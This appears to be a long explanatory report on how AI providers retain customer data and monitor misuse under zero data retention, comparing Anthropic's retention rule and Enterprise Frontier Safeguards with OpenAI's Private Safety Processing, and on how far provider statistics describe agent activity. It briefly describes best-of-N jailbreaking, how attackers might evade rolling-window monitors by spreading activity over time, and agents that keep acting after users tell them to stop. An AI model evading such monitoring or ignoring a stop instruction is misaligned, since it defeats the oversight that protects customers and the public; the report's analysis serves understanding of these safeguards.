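When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the model's developer may never hold the customer's content. A useful guide to who holds it is which company acts as data processor, meaning the company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf. For Claude, Anthropic is the data processor wherever it operates the model, including on Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed version, the cloud company is the data processor. Microsoft says Foundry customers can also get zero data retention.

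Bedrock customers choose a retention mode. In the strictest, called "none", AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer. The looser modes permit but do not require AWS to store content and, for a few models, to have its own staff review it. Claude Opus 4.8 can run without retention, so AWS stores none of its prompts or outputs for review, whichever mode the customer selects. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, according to the current edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

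These terms can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now treats this data-sharing mode as obsolete and says it doesn't share content with model developers, even for customers who still have the mode turned on.

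AWS has also dropped a sentence from *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that said it might compile classifier metrics and share them with model developers. Anthropic could have learned something from these metrics about agents whose prompts it never receives. AWS may have stopped sharing the metrics, or it may only have stopped mentioning them.

Google requires Fable 5 customers to share retained data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's documentation, that data stays in Google's environment. Customers can't tell from these two sources whether Anthropic receives their prompts.

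The table below shows what a model's developer can observe by each route. It assumes default settings and excludes Anthropic's most capable models, for which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) generally requires 30-day retention.

| Route | Token counts | Content during processing | Stored content | Derived signals | Links between requests | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
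| Consumer account | Yes | Yes | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes | Yes, within a conversation | Possible, for example of flagged chats |
| Standard API | Yes | Yes | Usually up to 30 days | Yes | Partly, by matching text | Possible, for example of flagged content |
| API with ZDR | Yes | Yes | Only the exceptions | Some, such as safety scores | Briefly, from cached hashes | Only of retained exceptions |
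| Cloud platform, developer runs the model (Claude on Foundry) | Yes | Yes | Depends on the customer's terms | Yes | As for the API | Possible for flagged content |
| Cloud platform, cloud company runs the model (Bedrock) | Possibly sales totals | No | No | Unclear | No | Only by the cloud company |
| Customer runs downloaded weights | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The consumer row follows Anthropic's practice, as described in its *How long do you store my data?*. The entry for Bedrock's token counts is partly a guess. AWS presumably has to report sales of Anthropic's models to Anthropic, but AWS's pages on data protection and retention don't specify how detailed those reports are.

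### Classifying content without storing it

Providers can still observe some activity under ZDR, as the table shows. Their computers must read a prompt for the model to answer it, and providers already run other software on the same text. OpenAI's scan for abuse images works under ZDR. Anthropic's safety systems examine ZDR sessions, which is how it can retain flagged ones, and it has told ZDR customers that it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

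Microsoft does something similar for OpenAI's models on Azure. Approved customers can turn off storage and human review, and can check a setting called "ContentLogging" to confirm that storage is off. But Microsoft may still have AI models review these customers' prompts and outputs as they pass through, and can restrict access if the review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse.

The same method could produce statistics about agents. Suppose a provider checks each ZDR request for the description of a payment tool, counts the matches each day, and discards the text. After a month it would know what share of requests came from agents that could order payments, without having stored any prompts. If it saved one yes-or-no label per account, it could also count the firms using such agents.

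For some questions, this would lose little information. The invoice agent's third request contains the whole exchange up to that point, so a classifier could assess almost the whole session from that request alone.

Other questions would be much harder to answer, because the provider can't search deleted text to answer a question it thought of later. Anthropic's clustering method, which can find activities nobody had predicted, needs at least summaries of many conversations at once. A provider would have to store those summaries for a while, and customers might well object that a summary of their prompt is still their content.

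The labels would also be hard to check, because under ZDR the provider has no sample of text to compare them with. The provider could measure error rates on ordinary API traffic and assume they are the same for ZDR customers, but this could easily be wrong if many ZDR customers are banks or law firms whose agents do unusual work.

### Permission to compile statistics

Anthropic and OpenAI define zero data retention (ZDR) by what they store. A daily count of requests that include payment tools isn't a prompt or a response, so storing it would not obviously breach either definition. The published descriptions of ZDR don't address whether the provider may read the text to make the count.

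Other parts of the contract may restrict such counts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, treated prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information and allowed Anthropic to use them only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under those terms. The main text gave Anthropic no explicit right to compile statistics from them. A customer could reasonably have argued that an economic index was not part of the service it had bought. Anthropic could have replied that a total covering thousands of firms reveals nothing confidential about any of them.

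Anthropic now tells business customers that it may anonymise their data for research or statistics, and keep the anonymised data for longer, "if permitted in your contract". That is the clearest public statement from any of the three companies, but the permission depends on contracts, most of which are private. An outsider can't tell how many customers have given permission, or whether any of them also have ZDR.

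Google sets stricter limits, at least on its abuse logs. It may use prompts logged after suspicious activity only to check whether the customer has broken its rules, which seems to rule out studying what agents do. OpenAI's API documentation allows the company to use system data, which excludes customer content, to manage and operate its services. The documentation doesn't state whether OpenAI may label business customers' prompts to publish economic statistics.

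The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds further conditions. It distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller. If the supplier's email contains a sales clerk's name and phone number, the wholesaler is the controller of those details and Anthropic is the processor. Under Article 28, Anthropic may process them only on the wholesaler's documented instructions. If Anthropic used them for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis.

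Article 5 of the GDPR treats further use of personal data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, and truly anonymous information falls outside the regulation. But software has to process personal details before it can remove them, so a processor needs authority for that step. This applies even under zero data retention, because reading an email for a fraction of a second to update a count is still processing. The simplest solution is for the customer to agree to this processing in the contract.

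Similarly, under American health law, a provider that handles a hospital's patient records may use them to create anonymised data only if its agreement with the hospital allows it.

These laws do little to protect the ledger line, which records that one company owes another €4,180. It may contain no personal data, and its confidentiality depends mainly on the contract. A provider could therefore still need the wholesaler's consent after satisfying every data-protection rule, and that consent would not necessarily remove its duties to the clerk.

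### Traffic of unknown size

The published indices probably leave out most ZDR traffic. The Anthropic Economic Index takes its API figures from a sample of transcripts, and a transcript Anthropic never stored can't be in a sample drawn later. ZDR requests could appear only if Anthropic labelled them as they arrived, or if they fell under one of the exceptions. This is an inference from how the Index works, since Anthropic's retention terms don't mention it.

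Figures that need only metadata can include ZDR customers. OpenAI could include them when it ranks industries by how intensively they use its API, because token counts are still available under ZDR. Combining such figures with ones based on content, which leave out ZDR customers, can therefore be misleading. For example, anyone who multiplied the share of API records that involve programming by a provider's total API tokens would be assuming that ZDR customers do the same mix of work as everyone else.

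No provider appears to have published the share of its traffic that runs under ZDR, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much is missing, but they can calculate how much it could matter. Let *z* be the share of calls under ZDR and *p* the share of the remaining calls that have a given feature. The share of all calls that have the feature is then between (1 − *z*)*p* and (1 − *z*)*p* + *z*. The lower limit applies if no ZDR call has the feature, and the upper limit applies if they all do.

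In Anthropic's study of tool calls, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved. Suppose the study left out customers with zero data retention. If those customers made 5% of all calls, the share across all calls could be anywhere from about 69% to 74%. If they made 30%, the range would be about 51% to 81%.

Estimates for rare actions are much more sensitive to missing data. Even with only 5% of calls missing, the overall rate of irreversible actions could be as high as 5.8%, about seven times the study's figure of 0.8%, if every missing call were irreversible. That is unlikely, but a rate of only about 17% among ZDR customers would double the overall figure, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to rule that out.

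The gap may also vary by country. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its content outside the United States, such as in Japan or Australia, must first get approval for special abuse-monitoring controls such as ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Firms that choose local storage are therefore more likely to be missing from studies that use OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs, and a low count of agents in Japan might partly reflect Japanese firms' preference for local storage.

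## Misuse monitoring on records the customer holds

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits the misuse a provider's safety staff can find, as well as what its researchers can measure. The provider's software can check each request from a ZDR customer as it arrives, but it then discards the text, so it can't compare that request with later ones. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that this check was too weak for their most capable models. Both have since turned to customer-held monitoring, in which the provider's software looks for misuse in records that stay in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys. Because this software reads many sessions together, it might also seem a promising way to measure what agents do collectively.

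### Evidence spread over many requests

At a press briefing in August, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may show that the person is attempting a cyberattack (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

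Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as honest users to have a certain kind of conversation. After one such conversation, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 3 in 100,000, far too low to act on. After ten, if each is independent evidence, the odds are 59,049 (3^10) to 100,000, a probability of about 37%. Software that keeps no record of earlier conversations, or that attributes the ten conversations to ten different accounts, never calculates a probability above about 3 in 100,000.

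Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one it should refuse. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would give the sender a 95% chance of at least one answer. Sending 300 variations in an hour is easy to recognize as a jailbreaking attempt, even though each one viewed alone looks like a single failed attempt.

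Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect from single requests. Each request a thief sends with the wholesaler's API key might look ordinary, and only a comparison with the account's usual traffic would show a change.

The companies' argument is weaker for misuse within a single session. For example, OpenAI mentions agents that continue after their user tells them to stop, but the latest request in such a session will often contain both that instruction and what the agent did next.

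CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. The companies and their customers therefore had to decide what to store and who should hold it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic acted first, requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs from 9 June 2026 for what it calls Mythos-class models, on every platform that offers them. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule changed nothing for consumers or for businesses on ordinary terms, whose data Anthropic already kept. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep that arrangement for other models but had to turn on retention wherever they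 used Mythos-class models. Anthropic said it would not impose a similar requirement for the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one in certain cases, such as when automated systems had flagged it. A log they could not alter recorded each access.

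In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

Many customers in regulated industries understood the reasoning but still found the models difficult to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their objections. A company that lets a new supplier store its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some companies must also limit who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance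 that the companies' own staff have to read it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that customers had never objected to review itself, only to who did it. It also notes that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but didn't claim this had to be 30 days.

### OpenAI's preview

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which extends OpenAI's automated checks from single interactions to groups of related ones. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have.

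When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert, investigates with its own records, and can share material with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to present retention as unnecessary. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI was already testing the system with early customers, including, according to Bloomberg, Microsoft and Databricks, but had published few technical details. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September.

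By early December 2026, there was no public sign of the white paper or a general release, though OpenAI may have extended the system to more customers without announcing it. In late November, Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported that OpenAI was offering ZDR on its most advanced models to eligible customers. It was also running early tests of private inference, the article reported, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its models process them.

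### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Customers can keep the monitored records in their own accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems compare recent requests over a rolling window and look for serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to acquire the means for cyber or biological attacks. Any flags go to the customer's staff.

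Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers and that its conversations covered every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security fairly describes this as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. A small firm might have asked for something else, such as someone to read the alerts for it.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. For almost three months, those customers could use the models without the retention that Anthropic had called essential in August. Commercial pressure probably played some part in this exception. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone, but it had given the theft of such companies' credentials as one of its reasons for keeping data.

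EFS entered public beta on 23 November for customers using Claude through Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for developers, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation. It doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, code-execution containers or the session data of Claude Managed Agents. These exclusions limit the privacy promise but don't necessarily limit monitoring, since Anthropic stores the transcripts of its managed agents itself.

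EFS gives customers less privacy than an ordinary ZDR policy, although Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that both give "complete privacy". Under ordinary ZDR, nobody has to store the conversation, whereas, according to Metz, customers using Mythos and Fable models under EFS must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. (The Stack reported in September that customers would apply their own retention policies, so they may have more control over where the records are stored than over how long they are kept.) A stored copy can leak, and a court can order the customer to preserve it. The New York Times case against OpenAI showed how useful it can be to have no logs.

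### What each company learns

The table compares the three arrangements. The first column describes the June rule where Anthropic runs the model, and the last applies when the customer has turned on all of EFS's privacy options.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI in a planned option | The customer |
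| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Prompts and outputs across requests | Prompts and responses across related interactions | Prompts, responses and possibly the model's reasoning, over a rolling window |
| What the provider learns | An alert, and the text if a reviewer opens it | The alert's category and severity | An alert, monitoring metadata and the customer's report |
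| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with exceptions for eligible customers | No general release announced | Public beta |

Anthropic announced in September that flags would go directly to customers and that none of its employees would need to review them, but it did not make clear what the company itself would receive. In November, Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's work on safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't access the related data.

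Abdullahi adds in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata, and that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, the team has seven days to respond. Anthropic may therefore learn more about an incident than OpenAI would, because it receives the customer's conclusion, whereas OpenAI's customers can choose whether to share anything.

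An EFS alert, called a Safety Case, gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. Reviewers presumably have to look up the conversation in their firm's own logs or use a tool that unlocks the stored records.

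On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the entire data flow stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Turow, however, said that the cloud service runs the software and that an alert also goes to Anthropic. The two accounts could both be right if only the content has to stay in the cloud company's environment, but it isn't certain that Anthropic receives every alert from those platforms.

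An alert's category and severity give a provider little basis for deciding whether to restrict a customer. A bank testing its own defences and a thief breaking into someone else's could both produce a severe hacking alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has given few details on how it will handle false alarms, beyond saying that customers can appeal.

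Customers also take on much of the work of investigating alerts. If a bank's agents ran two million sessions a month and one in 10,000 set off a false alarm, its staff would have 200 false alarms to clear each month, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. A large bank could manage this easily, but the wholesaler with the invoice agent may not have a security team. Gogia argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

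The amount of activity the software can compare also matters. Metz reports that it will run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Anthropic hadn't stated the length of the rolling window when it announced EFS, and Help Net Security pointed out that an attacker might hide by spreading activity over time. If a customer deletes its records after the required 30 days, the software can't compare events more than 30 days apart unless it stores notes of its own.

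Customers have to trust that the software reveals only what the provider says it does. Gogia considers such systems entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technical guarantees that could help. One is confidential computing, where a program runs in protected memory that the computer's operator can't read. Another is remote attestation, where the hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running, so customers can check the program before releasing their keys.

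OpenAI's August post doesn't specify whether Private Safety Processing uses either technique. Even if it does, attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it detects attacks well or defines misuse reasonably. Each update also gives the customer a new program to check. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the remaining challenges.

### Ten purchasing agents

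Suppose ten chocolate makers each have an agent that buys hazelnuts, and all ten agents run on the same model. Each normally orders 100 tonnes a week. When a weather service reports frost in a major growing region, each agent orders 300 tonnes, because the model tends to treat such news as a reason to stock up. If every extra 100 tonnes raises the market price by 1%, one agent acting this way would raise it by 2%, but the ten together raise it by 20% for everyone buying hazelnuts that week, including small bakeries.

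None of the agents has contacted another, and each ordered according to its owner's instructions. A human buyer might have made the same decision, but ten would probably have disagreed about how serious the frost was, and their orders would have varied more.

Neither Private Safety Processing nor EFS would be likely to report this. This is an inference from the published descriptions, since neither company has published its full detection rules, but almost every part of the two designs supports it.

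The software would find no misuse, even if it read all ten firms' records side by side. Ten suspicious conversations can add up to strong evidence because an attacker is more likely than an honest user to have each one. But an honest buyer is about as likely as a dishonest one to order 300 tonnes of hazelnuts after a frost, so each order barely changes the odds of wrongdoing, and so do all ten together.

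The provider probably wouldn't compare the ten customers' records, because they would be in ten storage accounts under ten sets of keys. Anthropic wants to correlate data across accounts, and OpenAI wants to detect people who coordinate across them. But one customer can have many accounts, and neither company's announcement describes software that compares one customer's stored text with another's. A provider could still compare alerts from different customers. Ten alerts about stolen credentials in one afternoon would be informative, but ten ordinary hazelnut orders wouldn't produce any alerts.

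If one of the orders did set off a false alarm, the alert would include a category of harm but not the tonnage or the price. The chocolate maker's security team would look up the transcript, find a sensible purchase and close the case, which would be the right decision as far as its own firm was concerned.

The answer is less certain if the agents had exchanged messages and agreed on a price. Their records would then contain evidence of price fixing, which is illegal in many countries. Neither company has said that it looks for cartels. However, EFS is also meant to detect agents that act beyond their users' intentions, so it might alert a chocolate maker that never asked its agent to join a cartel. Anthropic would then learn that something had happened at that customer, and perhaps at the others, but it would need the customers' reports to find out that the cases were connected.

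### Totals instead of suspects

Measuring the hazelnut agents' effect would require the total tonnage they ordered that week and in the weeks before, but not which firm ordered what or whether anyone meant harm. Software that already reads a firm's stored records could in principle add up the firm's orders where the records are held and send out only the total.

The firms might object to revealing even that number, but cryptographic methods can hide each firm's figure and still give the correct total. In a simple version, two firms agree on a secret random number, say 5,000. One adds it to its 300 tonnes and reports 5,300, while the other subtracts it from its own 300 and reports −4,700. Neither report reveals anything useful alone, but they add up to the correct total of 600 tonnes. With ten firms, each pair can do the same.

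Someone would still have to decide in advance to count hazelnuts. The companies' stated purposes for the data could be a bigger obstacle. Abdullahi reports that EFS uses customer data only for automated safety monitoring. Anthropic's new system would probably need new terms before it could produce market statistics. A provider might argue that a 20% price rise caused by its model is a safety matter, but customers who agreed to have their data searched for hackers could reasonably disagree.

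The June rule would have made this kind of measurement easier. If all ten chocolate makers had used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own platform, their prompts would have been on Anthropic's systems for 30 days, and Anthropic could, with permission, have used software to compare them. Anthropic collected the data for safety work, however, and did not propose using it for statistics. Under EFS, the same prompts would be in storage that Anthropic can't open. EFS therefore helps a provider detect misuse better than ordinary ZDR does, but adds very little to what the provider knows about agents collectively.

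Alert counts are also a poor substitute for statistics on misuse. If a provider received 40 alerts in December and 80 in January, misuse might have doubled, but so might the number of customers, or an update might have made the software more sensitive. Customers' reports could help identify false alarms, but nobody would report a case the software had missed.

The two tasks also tolerate different errors. A detector that catches 60% of attacks is useful because a customer can stop each attack it catches, but a count that includes only 60% of hazelnut orders is misleading unless someone knows how much is missing. A count can still be useful despite many wrong labels if the errors cancel out or someone can correct for them, whereas a single false alert can put an innocent customer under suspicion. A provider that tuned its software to find attackers would still need a separate, random sample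 of ordinary sessions to learn what most agents do.

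## How far one provider's figures describe the whole economy

Even a random sample of one provider's sessions describes only that provider's customers. Questions about aggregate agent activity usually concern everyone's agents, including those that run on a competitor's model or on a factory's own server. How well a provider can answer them depends on its coverage, the share of all relevant agent activity that its records include.

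Suppose a provider's records cover 30% of the agent activity in a country, and 20% of the recorded activity is unsupervised. The provider then knows of unsupervised activity equal to 6% of the national total. The national figure could be anywhere from 6%, if people supervise all of the unrecorded activity, to 76%, if they supervise none of it. The provider can't narrow that range without some assumption about the unrecorded activity.

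In general, if coverage is *c* and a share *p* of the covered activity has some feature, the share *P* of all activity with that feature satisfies

*c* × *p* ≤ *P* ≤ *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*).

The same reasoning gave the limits for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The distance between the limits is 1 − *c*, so more data from the same customers doesn't reduce it. A random sample of a million records would reduce the sampling error on the 20% to under a tenth of a percentage point, but the range for the country would still be 70 points wide.

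Assumptions can narrow the range. An analyst who was confident that between 10% and 40% of the missing activity was unsupervised could put the national share between 13% and 34%. If a second provider's records covered another 40% of activity, and 30% of that was unsupervised, the range would shrink to between 18% and 48%, provided both companies defined "unsupervised" the same way. A random sample of 400 agents from the whole country would narrow the range more than either, with a margin of error of about 4 points, but drawing it would require a list of all the agents.

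Coverage also depends on what is being measured. A provider might handle 30% of agents' tool calls but only 5% of the money agents move, because banks run their payment agents elsewhere. Low coverage is less of a problem for minimum counts. If a provider correctly identifies 50,000 agents that can spend money without approval, at least 50,000 exist, however many it misses.

### Activity outside the records

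Anthropic's published API figures include only traffic that customers send directly to the company. Its revenue gives a rough idea of how much activity those figures leave out. Xataka's *Amazon y Google son accionistas, proveedores y canal de venta de Anthropic*, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. An earlier confidential version of the prospectus put the share sold through Amazon and Google at 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relies on Reuters' account of it.

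These percentages can't be converted directly into the share of Claude's activity that the index covers. Some customers who pay through a marketplace use a version of Claude that Anthropic operates, and the amount of agent activity per dollar of revenue can vary widely. Still, an index that leaves out much of what Anthropic sells through other companies' clouds could easily miss a large part of Claude's work.

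Several gaps together can reduce coverage sharply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider's models handle 40% of a country's agent activity, that half of this comes through channels it records, and that a tenth of that half is under ZDR. Its coverage is 40% × 50% × 90%, or 18%. If 20% of the covered activity is unsupervised, the national share could be from about 4% to 86%.

The missing activity probably also differs from the rest. Xataka notes that companies buy almost all their software through their cloud supplier. An established firm may well get Claude that way, while a start-up may find it easier to go to Anthropic directly. Banks and hospitals with ZDR have to satisfy auditors, so they may require a person to approve more of their agents' actions. If they do, leaving them out makes agents in general look less supervised than they are.

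Omitting models that firms run on their own machines could bias the figures in the opposite direction. A factory might use a small downloaded model to sort thousands of maintenance messages a day with nobody supervising it. Someone whose account a provider has closed for misuse can also switch to a downloaded model. These biases may partly cancel out, so an analyst can't safely assume that the true level of supervision is higher or lower than a provider's figure.

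Trends in a provider's records can also mislead because customers change how they buy access. Suppose 100 firms use a provider directly and 50 of them approve every payment their agents make. If 30 of those 50 switch to a cloud platform, the share of firms in the provider's records that approve every payment falls from 50% to 29%, although no firm has changed its approval practice. This is a realistic concern because cloud sales have risen from 11% to almost half of Anthropic's revenue.

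A single large customer could have a similar effect. In 2025, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue, and most of its large customers could reduce or stop their spending at any time. According to Xataka, no customer exceeded 10% by the later prospectus, so the risk from any one customer seems to have fallen.

### The people in the records

Providers' users also differ from the working population. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of its users, about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of US employment. Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population, and some kinds of user may have been more likely to respond than others. But computer and mathematical tasks account for a similar share of Claude's use, so the survey itself isn't the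 main reason for the high share of programmers.

This pattern goes back to the first edition of Anthropic's index. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 37.2% of queries fell into the top category and suggested this could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. The next largest category, arts, design and media, accounted for 10.3%.

OpenAI's public data on individuals probably understate programming, because they leave out enterprise accounts and Codex. They could suggest that programming is a minor use of AI, and Anthropic's early figures that AI is mostly a tool for programmers. Averaging the two wouldn't help much, since both leave out the agents that firms build for themselves.

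Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose programmers delegate 60% of their AI tasks and everyone else delegates 20%. A sample with 30% programmers gives an average of 32%. Reweighting programmers to 4% of the sample lowers the average to about 22%. The correction works only if the non-programmers in the sample resemble those outside it, and a nurse who uses Claude every day may have little in common with one who has never opened it.

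Weighting Anthropic's survey by gender would make some difference to its results. Only 12% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to usage data were women, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after controlling for occupation. If women made up half the sample and the gap stayed the same, the average share of automated sessions would fall by about 2.8 points.

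Surveys of businesses can be even more selective. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* reports that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows, based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025. McCrory (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that only one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, rising to two in five in the information sector. Both figures could be accurate for the firms they describe, but 57% would be badly wrong for American companies in general.

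### Firms that use no AI

About four in five American companies don't use AI, according to McCrory's figure, so a provider has no records of them. When a customer stops sending requests, the provider can't easily tell whether the firm has stopped using AI or moved to a competitor.

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses about their use of AI. The sample can include firms that use no AI, firms that use several providers and firms that run models themselves, so the survey is a much better guide than any provider's records to how widely American businesses have adopted AI.

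A yes-or-no survey question about whether firms use AI is a poor guide to how much they use it. A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with a chatbot and an insurer with 10,000 agents would both answer yes. The person who fills in the form may also not know what AI their colleagues use.

Surveys and provider data can be more useful together. A survey could supply the share of firms that use AI, and a provider could estimate from its own customers how many of those firms have an agent that can pay bills. If the first share is 20% and the second is 30% (an invented figure), then 6% of all firms have such an agent. The result would still depend on whether the provider's customers resemble other providers' customers.

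### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Providers also can't tell from usage records what a firm would have done without AI. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, from trucking firms and dental practices to law firms and hedge funds.

Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two of the companies had fully automated a job and dismissed someone as a result. Another five had dismissed people who refused to use AI, and ten had hired people because of AI, mainly to introduce it and provide IT support. But two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Six start-ups built around AI estimated how many employees they would need without it, and their estimates averaged four times their actual workforce.

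A provider's records don't show the jobs that companies decide not to advertise. Layoff statistics barely capture them either, so interviews may be one of the few ways to find out about them. But interviewees can only guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and a founder who tells investors how few people the company needs may be inclined to guess high.

Contractors were worse off than employees. Nine companies had cut outside workers such as developers, customer service staff and lawyers, and one financial firm had let go well over a hundred contractors abroad. If that firm's agents now process the data, Anthropic might see the new activity, but it couldn't tell from the requests that people in another country used to do the work.

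The economists also asked what agents and other AI tools had replaced. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that interviewees described 100 internal tools in detail, of which 80 automated tasks that people had done by hand and 20 replaced software that the company used to buy. An agent that fills in a spreadsheet might send Claude the same requests whether it takes over a clerk's work or replaces a software subscription.

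Providers also could not see some obstacles to using agents. One company wanted an automated approval process to double the output of its expert reviewers, but the reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate. Elsewhere, workers saved time without telling their employer. One manager complained to the interviewers that staff spent the ten hours a week they gained walking their dogs. A provider that estimated productivity from completed tasks would count those hours as a gain for the firm.

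None of these counts describes the whole economy. Anthropic's economists chose the firms for variety rather than at random, and all of them were customers. TechRadar's *Anthropic says leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched* objects that the sample leaves out firms that tried Claude and gave up, or chose a rival. This seriously weakens any conclusion about how well AI works, because the firms it disappointed are the most likely to have left. It matters less for showing that a practice exists. If even a few firms buy AI services instead of hiring, official statistics on layoffs will miss part of AI's effect on jobs.

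### When people and records disagree

Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI. HackerNoon's *Anthropic Asked 1,250 People How They Really Use AI* reports that 65% described their use as augmentation and 35% as automation. Anthropic's usage data showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

People may like to think of themselves as being in charge, and the two studies also covered different samples. The researchers suggested another explanation: users may refine Claude's output after the chat ends. If a lawyer asks Claude for a contract, receives it in one reply and spends the afternoon rewriting it, Anthropic's software would probably label the conversation as automation, even though the lawyer did much of the work. The records are therefore not automatically more reliable than people's own accounts of how much they supervise AI.

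Anthropic found larger differences when it compared scientists' use of Claude with the activities they consider important and how they spend their time. The 528 scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and hypotheses as the activity most important to their results, but this made up only 4.2% of research sessions in chat and Cowork and 2.1% in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Gathering data takes an estimated 28.6% of researchers' time but made up less than 12% of sessions in either sample.

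Some of this work, such as collecting blood samples or counting birds, is done without a computer. Ideas may also come up in sessions that Claude labels as data analysis. The figures also depend on the product, as idea generation made up 8% of a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers. The survey's respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so it isn't a neutral benchmark.

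### Routers and public tool lists

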